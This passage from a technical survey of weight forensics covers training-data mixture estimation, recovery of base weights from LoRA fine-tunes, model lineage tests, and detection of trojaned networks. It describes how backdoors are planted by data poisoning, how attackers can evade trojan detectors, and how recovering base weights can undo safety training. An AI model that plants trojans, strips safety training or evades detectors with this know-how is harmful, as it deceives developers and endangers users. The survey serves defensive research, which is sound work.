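Classes within one dataset are also a limited stand-in for domains such as web pages, code and books. A classifier learns to favour the classes it saw most often, which may make class shares easier to recover. Huang and colleagues leave larger models with several stages of training to future work.

### Estimating shares from generated text

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates pretraining mixtures without the weights. It samples text from the model, sorts it into domains with a separate classifier, and corrects for the classifier's known errors. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of code and 20% of web text as code. If it labels 34% of the model's output as code, the true share of code, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34, so π is 20%.

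Accuracy here is the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures. With six broad domains, it was 94–95% for three of four models and 79% for the fourth. It fell to 62–66% with 17 domains and to 30% with 87 programming languages. Adding up the results of membership tests gave at most 48% on the broad domains, partly because the tests work better on some domains than others.

A high overlap score is less impressive when one domain dominates the data. OLMo-2's data was 95.5% web text, so guessing "all web" would score 95.5%, higher than LLMSurgeon's 89.2%. LLMSurgeon scored 86.4% on OLMo-3 but estimated the share of books at 3.4% instead of 12.6%, a large error for an author or publisher. Luo and colleagues also warn that later training on instructions and preferences can make a model's output less representative of its pretraining mixture.

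Published weights usually come with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary reflects the text used to build it. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that estimates the mixture of this text from the tokenizer and a few samples per domain. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) found that language shares are easier to predict than domain shares. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, so the tokenizer reveals nothing about the fine-tuning data.

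### Writing a skill document back from an adapter

An agent skill is a document that tells a language model how to handle a type of task, such as reviewing code. Instead of putting the document in every prompt, developers can make a LoRA adapter with a similar effect. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) try to recover the document from the adapter and its base model.

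Reading the weights alone identified the skill but recovered little of the text. One encoder picked the right document for all 37 test skills from 237 candidates. Another network was trained to turn the weights into input for a model that writes the text. It recovered about as many instructions from another skill's adapter (22.5%) as from the right one (22.7%), so it was not using the information in the adapter.

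The more successful method, the Executing Writer, runs the skill's adapter on its base model and adds a second adapter that makes the combined model write out the document. The second adapter is trained on over 10,000 pairs of documents and adapters, while the base model and the skill's adapter stay fixed. The same second adapter then works on new skills.

To score recovered documents, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues first list the key instructions in each original document. A judge model gives each instruction 1 point if the recovered document states it fully, half a point if it states it partially, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average of these scores, and it depends heavily on how the adapter was made.

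| Adapter | Coverage | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Produced from the document by another network | 39–44% | 1.3–1.5% |
| Trained to recite the document, rank 64 | 90–93% | 9–13% |
| Trained only on answers that followed the document | 1–2% | 8% |

The first row covers the 37 test skills, and the others cover the prose of 41 skills from a public benchmark. In the first row, the original document did not support 39% of what the Executing Writer wrote. A second judge put coverage in that row at about 60%, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the percentages.

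Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues consider the last row the common case in practice. Attaching those adapters restored 47–58% of the improvement that the original document gave, so they did contain the skill, but documents that the Executing Writer produced from them restored essentially none of that improvement.

For such adapters, the researchers tried an AI agent that runs the base and adapted models on tasks and writes instructions based on the differences. In a text-based household game, the base model won 25% of games on its own, 81% with the adapter, and 58% with the agent's instructions. But it also won 52% with instructions the agent wrote from an adapter for an unrelated task, and the difference between 52% and 58% is within the noise. The agent could apparently work out how to play well without the right adapter, so its instructions served the same purpose as the adapter but were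 not necessarily recovered from it.

The adapter mattered more when its behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for running software, into configuration files that followed particular naming conventions. Instructions written from this adapter produced exactly the right file 21% of the time, compared with 0% for instructions written from the wrong adapter.

### What an investigator needs in advance

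| Method | Access to models | Data needed | Knowledge of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Base and fine-tuned weights | A large pool with suitable texts | Type of task; the optimiser matters less |
| WARP | Base and fine-tuned weights | All domains, with labelled samples from the same source | Enough to train shadow models, for the trained readout |
| Executing Writer | Adapter and base model | Thousands of documents with adapters | Whether training stored the document |
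| LLMSurgeon | Generated text only | All domains, with labelled samples | Little, but later training can distort the result |

A rights holder needs to know whether the recovered data is the original training data or only equivalent to it. If SELECT picks a newspaper's articles from a pool, this shows that such articles would move the weights in the right direction, but another paper's reports on the same events might do the same. A fairer test would add comparable articles that the developer could not have had and check whether the newspaper's published articles score higher. This is close to a membership test and has the same difficulties. Near-verbatim output of distinctive passages is stronger evidence of copying.

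A developer who wants to keep a dataset secret has less reason to be reassured, because a competitor only needs data that works, and the examples Barbero and colleagues generated came close to the originals on most benchmarks. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues likewise warn that publishing only an adapter's weights doesn't keep the skill private.

Auditors can use mixture estimates to look for large discrepancies with what a developer has disclosed. WARP and LLMSurgeon both divide 100% among the domains the auditor lists, so neither can reveal a domain the auditor left out. Small shares are also hard to detect. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on data with 5%, 10% and 20% toxic text, and estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates rose in the right order but were all 2 to 3 points too high. Without a result for a model trained on no toxic text, an auditor could not tell whether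 an estimate of 3% meant the data contained any.

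## Model lineage: recovering base weights and family trees

SELECT and WARP both compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, but an investigator may not have the base weights or know which model the developer started from. Lineage is also evidence about training data, because a fine-tuned model carries traces of the data its ancestors were trained on.

### Recovering an unreleased base model

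Suppose a developer makes two rank-16 LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, merges each adapter into the weights, and publishes only the results. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W in the base model, the published versions are W + M₁ and W + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the adapters' changes and each has rank 16 at most. Subtracting one version from the other cancels W and leaves M₁ − M₂, which has rank 32 at most. Matrices of this size from two unrelated models would almost certainly differ by a matrix of rank 4,096, so anyone with the published weights can check whether the two fine-tunes share a base.

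Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, go further and recover W itself. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, takes the merged weights $W'_1, \dots, W'_n$ of several fine-tunes and looks for one shared matrix and a low-rank update for each fine-tune:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{rank} M_i \le r$$

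Two fine-tunes are not enough, because their difference can split into two updates in many ways. Take rank-1 updates to a 2 by 2 matrix, and suppose the fine-tunes differ by 1 in the top left entry and by −1 in the bottom right. Perhaps the first update added 1 at the top left and the second added 1 at the bottom right. But the first could equally have subtracted 1 at the bottom right and the second 1 at the top left, which implies a different W. Each further fine-tune has to fit the same W, and this narrows the choice. The search has four steps:

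1. Start with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as the estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each fine-tuned matrix, compute the SVD of the remainder, and keep the r largest pieces. They are the best rank-r estimate of that fine-tune's update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its fine-tuned matrix, and average the results to get a new estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, or 1,000 times for a language model.

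The search treats each weight matrix separately and works without training data or running the model. It works better if r starts at 1 and doubles whenever progress stalls. With this schedule, over 95% of the layers in Stable Diffusion reached a squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with under 40% when r was fixed.

An attacker who doesn't know the ranks can work them out from the differences. Three fine-tunes whose pairwise differences have ranks 24, 40 and 48 must have used ranks 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues automated this reasoning and got the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. They also mixed a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in with fine-tunes of version 1.5, and the method detected it because its difference from each of the others had full rank.

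The tests used public base models so that the recovered weights could be checked against the originals. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over the layers. A value of −16 corresponds to an error of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Error of a single fine-tune | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
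| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction training | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of the few layers that the method recovers badly, but the recovered models also behaved like the originals. The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, since those fine-tunes came from Civitai, a public site for sharing adapters. The researchers trained all the Mistral fine-tunes with their own script, varying mainly which 80% of one dataset they used. Higher ranks make recovery harder. With a fixed number of fine-tunes of the vision transformer, the log error rose from about −16 at rank 8 to no better than −10 at rank 32.

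A developer who publishes only the safety-trained versions of a model can't assume that the original stays secret. If there are enough versions and all of them used LoRA, an attacker can undo the safety training without writing any prompts. For Mistral, this took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. In early 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of models released this way, so they were warning about a practice that might develop. They also knew of no defence, and a developer can't take back weights that other people have downloaded.

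The attack needs several fine-tunes, and Horwitz and colleagues leave open the problem of full fine-tuning, which has no low-rank structure to exploit. The attack also recovers only what the fine-tunes have in common. If a developer did the safety training once and then made every variant from the result, the attacker should recover the safety-trained weights instead of the original ones.

### Rebuilding a family tree

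Often the base model is public, but nobody has recorded which fine-tunes came from it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) analysed over 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60% had no useful information about the model they started from. The paper's algorithm, MoTHer, reconstructs the family tree from the weights.

To find out which models are related, the algorithm measures the distance between their weights, averaged over the layers. Fine-tuning changes weights only a little, so a parent and its child are close together. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. For LoRA fine-tunes, the algorithm instead uses the rank of the difference between the two models' weights.

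A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For this, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

$$k(u) = \sum_{l} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

where $u_l$ stands for the weights in layer l and $\mu_l$ for their mean. The lists (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) both have a variance of 1, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task. They suggest that broad data requires more varied weights, but this is only an intuition. Variance, skewness and entropy did not change as consistently.

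The algorithm then builds the tree:

1. Group the models into separate families by weight distance. The investigator has to say how many families there are.
2. For each possible parent and child within a family, calculate a cost. This is their distance, plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests that the descent ran the other way.
3. Find the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of arrows that gives every model except the root exactly one parent and contains no loops.

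Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on sets of 105 image classifiers, with five families and three generations in each set. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA fine-tunes of varying rank, 96% when all had the same rank, and 94% for full fine-tunes. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, the reported figures are inconsistent, ranging from 83% to 90%. Accuracy was 79% on a single family of 121 models spanning five generations.

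The only test on models from outside the laboratory covered just five versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 to 1.5. MoTHer got three of the four links right, but made version 1.4 a child of 1.3 instead of its sibling. The researchers also had to specify that these versions came from continued general training, during which kurtosis rises. Otherwise the algorithm would have favoured links in the wrong direction. An investigator with an undocumented model may not know what kind of training produced it.

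*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) extends the tree to a map of public models in which a merged model can have several parents. The first version covers about 63,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 65,000 links between them. The site hosted over 1.5 million models, fewer than 30% of which named a parent, so most are missing from the map. Developers declared the links themselves, so the map doesn't show that anyone can recover lineage from weights on this scale.

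Knowing a model's relatives can help estimate missing benchmark scores. Among 17,500 relatives of Mistral 7B, only 300 had a published score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest relatives predicted its score with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. Horwitz and colleagues also point out that a model inherits the training data of its ancestors, so a data owner who finds that a model was trained on their dataset could follow the links to its descendants.

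### Testing whether two models are independent

MoTHer assigns a parent to every model except the root but doesn't estimate how likely each link is to be wrong, which matters a great deal in a dispute over copying. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore developed statistical tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. Two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they trained on the same data.

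The simplest test makes use of the fact that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what a network does:

1. Measure the similarity between the weights of model 1 and model 2.
2. Make T copies of model 1, each with its hidden neurons in a different random order, and measure the similarity of each copy to model 2.
3. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar as the original}}{T+1}$$

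With T = 99 reordered copies, p is 0.01 if the original is more similar to model 2 than every copy is. Random initialisation and the usual optimisers treat all neurons alike, so if model 1's neurons had started in a different order, training would have produced one of the reordered copies. If model 2 is independent of model 1, all 100 orderings are therefore equally likely, and the original has a 1% chance of being the most similar to model 2. This reasoning doesn't depend on how model 2 was made, so a developer can test someone else's model without having to trust them.

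Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take a million copies. A faster version matches each neuron in model 1 with the most similar neuron in model 2 and checks whether the matches follow the original order. In a fine-tune, each neuron tends to match the one in the same position in the other model. For independent models the matching is random, which gives an exact formula for the p-value. The test can also combine the results from all layers.

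Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For the 69 related pairs, the p-values were extremely small. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. The outputs of CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did.

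Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat these tests by shuffling the neurons. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues' robust test uses a feature of Llama-type models. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and multiplies their results, so anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way. The test runs the same text through both models and matches their neurons twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If neuron 5 in one model is a copy of neuron 812 in the other, both matchings should pair them. In unrelated models, the two matchings should agree only by chance.

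The robust test has no proof behind it, but its p-values on 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. As a harder check, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random starts. The test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive checkpoints. Four values are too few to establish a trend, but the last checkpoint came after only 18 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the values stay high over a full training run.

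None of these tests can tell a parent from a child, or either from two siblings with a common ancestor.

### Fingerprints that survive changes to the weights

A fingerprint is a summary of a model that stays nearly the same in its descendants. HuRef, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices. Reordering the units between two matrices cancels in their product, much as the matrix G cancels in BA for a LoRA adapter. But Zhu and colleagues found other changes that evade HuRef.

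REEF compares two models' internal representations. It runs the same inputs through both and uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. The order of the neurons doesn't affect this. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several fingerprints on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after reordering different parts of the network. REEF remained highly stable, while a direct comparison of the weights clearly deteriorated.

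A fingerprint has to be stable, but it also has to differ between unrelated models. According to *FNF* (2026), CKA gave high similarity scores even to clearly unrelated models. It also missed the link between Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, which was built by expanding Mistral from 32 to 48 layers. *FNF*'s proposed fingerprint found this link. It also gave a moderate score of 0.58 to Qwen2.5 and Qwen1.5, which *FNF* treats as a success. But if one developer trained both from scratch with similar data and methods, a test for copied weights should not detect a link between them.

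Other recent methods use the singular values of the weights. *SELF* (2025) combines them with eigenvalues of the attention weights, and its fingerprint changed by only 0.0049 when the whole model was reordered. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gate matrices and reports stable results after instruction tuning, quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) and pruning. Such summaries discard most of the information in the weights, so the risk of a chance match needs careful measurement. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method, MDIR, that provides p-values and handles both reordering and extensive further pretraining.

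### The Pangu dispute

A public accusation in July 2025 relied on a fingerprint. On 30 June, Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

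HonestAGI computed the standard deviation of each attention matrix, layer by layer, and compared the resulting profiles of the two models. It argued that further training hardly changes this profile. The reported correlation was 0.927, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though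 The Decoder notes an archived copy remains.

The test is open to serious criticism because it reduces a matrix with millions of entries to a single number and ignores how the entries are arranged. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* attributes the profile to the interaction of architecture and training, so developers who used similar designs and training methods might produce similar profiles without sharing weights. A correlation of 0.927 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often independent models score as high. Raw distances between weights had similarly misled earlier researchers, and became reliable only when Zhu and colleagues compared them with those of reordered copies.

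The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code. Open-source licences usually allow this and often require the notice to stay, so it doesn't show that Huawei also reused the weights. Huawei's denial gave outsiders nothing they could check, and the public evidence from both sides leaves the question open. Since Huawei released the model, a test that matches individual neurons would settle it better.

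### Merging, pruning, distillation and retraining

| Method | Changes it tolerates | Changes that weaken or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral DeTuning | Different LoRA ranks | Full fine-tuning, reordered neurons, pruning after the merge |
| MoTHer | Quantization, moderate pruning | Reordered neurons, merging |
| Independence test by neuron order | Long further training | Reordered neurons, different layer sizes |
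| Robust independence test | Reordering, removal of layers or neurons, retraining of single layers | Retraining of most layers at once is untested |
| REEF | Reordering | Added layers |

The entries on reordering and pruning for Spectral DeTuning follow from the algebra, since both destroy the low rank of the weight differences. For MoTHer, reordering would spoil the distances between models but not the kurtosis, which doesn't depend on the order of the weights.

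Pruning can mean setting small weights to zero, or cutting out whole neurons or layers. When Horwitz and colleagues removed 90% of the weights the first way, MoTHer's accuracy fell only from 89% to 85%, and it was still 68% after they removed 99%. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B by the second method, and Zhu and colleagues used their robust test to identify which layers of the larger model the smaller one came from. The test also indicated that the 8,192 neurons Meta kept in the first feed-forward layer were spread across the original 14,336.

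MoTHer assigns each model only one parent, but a model made by averaging two models' weights has two. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues merged pairs drawn from three image models and fine-tuned the merged models. By comparing weights, they correctly identified both parents every time, but there were only three candidates.

To test whether retraining could hide a model's origin, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tune of Llama 2 and replaced its feed-forward layers, one at a time, with new layers trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. The robust test still linked every retrained layer to Llama 2, with values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. They consider an adversary who retrains layers this way only somewhat strong, because someone with more computing power could retrain many layers together.

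Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs, is a much bigger gap in tests for copied weights. If the new model starts from random weights, it inherits none of the other model's weights, and Zhu et al. define the two as independent. He et al. report that their fingerprint survives changes related to distillation, but this could be evidence of copied weights only if the new model started from weights it shares with the other model. A developer could train a new model from random weights entirely on a competitor's outputs without being flagged by such a test.

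## Detecting trojaned networks from their weights

A model's lineage shows which developers' weights the model contains, but not what each developer trained into them. Any of them could have planted a trojan (also called a backdoor), which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

### Planting a trojan

The usual method is to poison the training data. The attacker copies some training examples, adds the trigger to each copy, changes its label to a target class, and puts the copies into the training set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, write a poisoned example as

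$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\left((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\right), \qquad y' = y_t$$

where x is the original input, t is the trigger pattern and $y_t$ is the target class. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α sets how transparent the trigger is. A small mask with α = 0 gives a solid patch, such as a sticker that makes a road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. A mask over the whole image with α = 0.9 gives a faint overlay.

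The model learns to link the trigger with the target class from the poisoned examples, and learns the normal task from the clean ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, digit classifiers trojaned with a patch were 98.4% accurate on clean images, compared with 98.5% for clean models, and the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. An accuracy test doesn't reveal the trojan because none of the test images contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical because a 4-by-4 greyscale patch has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible patterns, although patterns close to the real one may also work.

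### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu and colleagues adapted the shadow-model recipe to trojans in a method called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender doesn't know what kind of trojan to look for, so the shadow models have to cover many kinds:

1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on a small clean dataset, 2% of the size of the full training set.
2. Pick a random mask, pattern, transparency, target class and share of poisoned data, and train a trojaned shadow model with these settings. Do this 2,048 times.
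3. Generate ten random inputs, called queries. Run every shadow model on them, and join each model's ten outputs into one list.
4. Train a meta-classifier to tell from the list whether a model has a trojan. At the same time, adjust the queries themselves by gradient descent so that the outputs of clean and trojaned models differ more.
5. Run the target model on the tuned queries and give its outputs to the meta-classifier.

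Tuning the queries requires gradients through the shadow models, which the defender owns. From the target model, MNTD needs only class probabilities, not parameters. The meta-classifier therefore doesn't have to account for neuron order, and a single one can handle several architectures.

The meta-classifier detected trojaned networks with an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and attack, covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. It also detected kinds of trojan that were not among the shadow models. For example, the AUC was at least 0.98 for trojans that shift every class to the next one instead of sending all inputs to one target. On photographs of cats and dogs, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.90 for architectures absent from the meta-classifier's training data. Training only on clean shadow models and flagging anything unusual was much less reliable,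 and sometimes no better than guessing.

An attacker who knows the meta-classifier and its queries can evade detection every time by adding the meta-classifier's score to the trojaned network's training loss. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a version in which the defender gives the meta-classifier secret random weights and tunes only the queries. This version had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.97 against attackers who trained their networks to evade their own random meta-classifiers.

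Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, use a closely related method for image classifiers. They also learn a set of input patterns and classify a network as clean or trojaned from its outputs on them. They tested the method on thousands of networks trained on four image datasets.

### The target class in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) describes a detection method that uses only the network's parameters and needs no shadow models. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. Each training image adds a multiple of the layer's input to every row, and this multiple is positive only in the row for the image's label. In most image classifiers the inputs to the last layer are never negative, so in clean training only pictures of cats can increase the weights in the "cat" row. If "cat" is the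 target of a trojan, poisoned pictures of dogs, ships and other classes are also labelled "cat", so features from every class add to that row. Its average weight should therefore be unusually high.

To test this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute Dixon's Q, the gap between the two largest averages divided by the range from smallest to largest. If the largest average in an eight-class model is 0.02, the next is 0 and the smallest is −0.02, Q is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

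They applied the test to 676 image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme, of which 174 had trojans. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, the test with a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of trojaned models and flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Trojaned models are probably much rarer among public models than in this collection, so most public models the test flagged would probably be clean.

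The other trigger was an Instagram filter applied to the whole image. According to the paper's text, the test missed 2% of models trojaned with this trigger while flagging 9% of clean ones, but the paper's table of thresholds gives 16% missed when 9% of clean models are flagged. Models with more poisoned training data tended to have a higher Q, so making a trigger more reliable may also make the trojan easier to detect. The reasoning assumes a single target class, so it doesn't cover trojans that make the model label each class as the next one.

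### Linear classifiers and the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the programme supplied the shadow models, a labelled set of clean and trojaned models that each team used to build a detector. The detector was then scored on models the team hadn't seen.

A trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect it to have larger weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that this isn't so. In one round of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was no better than a coin toss for telling clean from trojaned models. A classifier that used the size of each layer separately was 64% accurate. They had much more success with individual weights:

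1. Take models with the same architecture. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, and subtract the weights of the public model from which they were all fine-tuned.
2. Train a small classifier on each block, and keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from trojaned models.
3. Keep the 1,000 individual weights from these blocks that are most informative on their own.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

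The table gives the AUC of this method and of a second method from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The second method summarises each layer with statistics such as the mean, the norm and the singular values, then trains a classifier on them. The last column shows the best competing entry when Huster and colleagues published their results.

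| Round | Type of model | Linear classifier | Layer statistics | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
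| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

In round 13, the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models, and the linear classifier did hardly better than guessing. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input change that sets off the trojan. But the linear method can still work when the trigger is new. When Huster and colleagues trained it on small image classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another kind, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

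That result depended on sorting the weights within each block by size, which removes the effect of neuron order. Sorting helped a lot when models started from different random weights, raising the AUC in a separate competition from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned models in round 11. Fine-tunes of the same model already share a neuron order, so sorting only discards information about where each weight was.

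The linear method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture. Round 9 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the method's classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models that the organisers had since released, the average AUC was still only 0.77.

Larger models also seem to be harder to check for trojans. Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. They suggest that fitting a trojan into a small network requires noticeable changes to its weights, while in a large network the change can be spread over many weights that aren't needed for the main task. They also warn that larger models give a detector more features, so it needs more models to train on to avoid overfitting. The drop in accuracy could therefore partly reflect having too few models to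 train on.

A positive result doesn't prove sabotage either. Reese and colleagues found that clean training can produce "natural trojans". For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass may have a weakness that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

### Language models and adapters

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when there are reference models to compare against. In large, complex models, they conclude, the trace a trojan leaves in the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in later rounds, but they consider traditional detection methods infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs.

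The outlier in the final layer also seems to be missing from language models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined models that the researchers had trained to find faulty code and trojaned by renaming variables. In four of them, fine-tuning had changed only the final layer, so any trace of the trojan had to be there. The trigger worked more than 60% of the time, but the weights for the target class showed no major shift. One possible reason is that Fields and colleagues' argument assumes non-negative inputs to the final layer, which language models often don't have.

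Results on LoRA adapters look much better. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes PEFTGuard (2025), which was trained on thousands of labelled adapters, as the first detector designed for fine-tunes of this kind. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses the singular values and geometry of the weight updates, and reports perfect separation of clean and trojaned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on held-out benchmarks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computed 19 summary statistics from the 196 products BA in each rank-16 adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Simple measures of the update's size separated clean and trojaned adapters perfectly.

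Size distinguished trojaned adapters from clean ones but didn't work for complete models, probably because an adapter contains only the fine-tuning. But the size of an update also depends on the training settings, as it does when counting training images, so a perfect score may not hold for adapters from public sites. An attacker could also adjust the settings to make a trojaned adapter resemble a clean one. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves adaptive attackers and larger changes in the data to future work.

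### LoRA as Oracle

Arazzi and Nocera use adapters as a tool for examining a complete model instead of as the thing to examine. Their method, LoRAcle, attaches a new adapter to a suspect image classifier for each class and trains it briefly on images of that class. They expect the target class of a trojan to need only a small update that points in much the same direction as the existing weights, since the model already has a shortcut to it. For each class c, they measure the relative size of the update and its alignment with the frozen weights W:

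$$E_c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}, \qquad C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_c\rVert}$$

The method rescales both measures so that classes are comparable, then subtracts size from alignment. The class with the highest result is the suspected target. The method does this twice, once with real clean images and once with images synthesised from the model itself. If the two results agree, it returns one class. Otherwise, it returns a short list.

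With 20% of the training data poisoned, LoRAcle ranked the true target first in 86.7% of models. The best of three competing methods, which needs no data, did so in 80.0%. LoRAcle's score fell to 73.3% when it used only size and to 67.2% when it used only alignment.

Weaker poisoning was much harder to find. With 1% of the data poisoned, the list for the ten-class CIFAR-10 models had about three classes on average and contained the target 42% of the time, compared with 30% for three classes picked at random. The method also failed on three of four CIFAR-10 architectures when the attacker used a "clean-label" trojan, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

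These tests mostly involve identifying the target class in a model known to have a trojan. LoRAcle is less convincing at detecting whether a model has a trojan at all. The two results agreed on a supposed target 42% of the time on clean models with ten classes and 46% of the time on CIFAR-10 models with 1% poisoned data, so agreement hardly distinguishes a lightly poisoned model from a clean one. False alarms were rarer (8%) on datasets with more classes.

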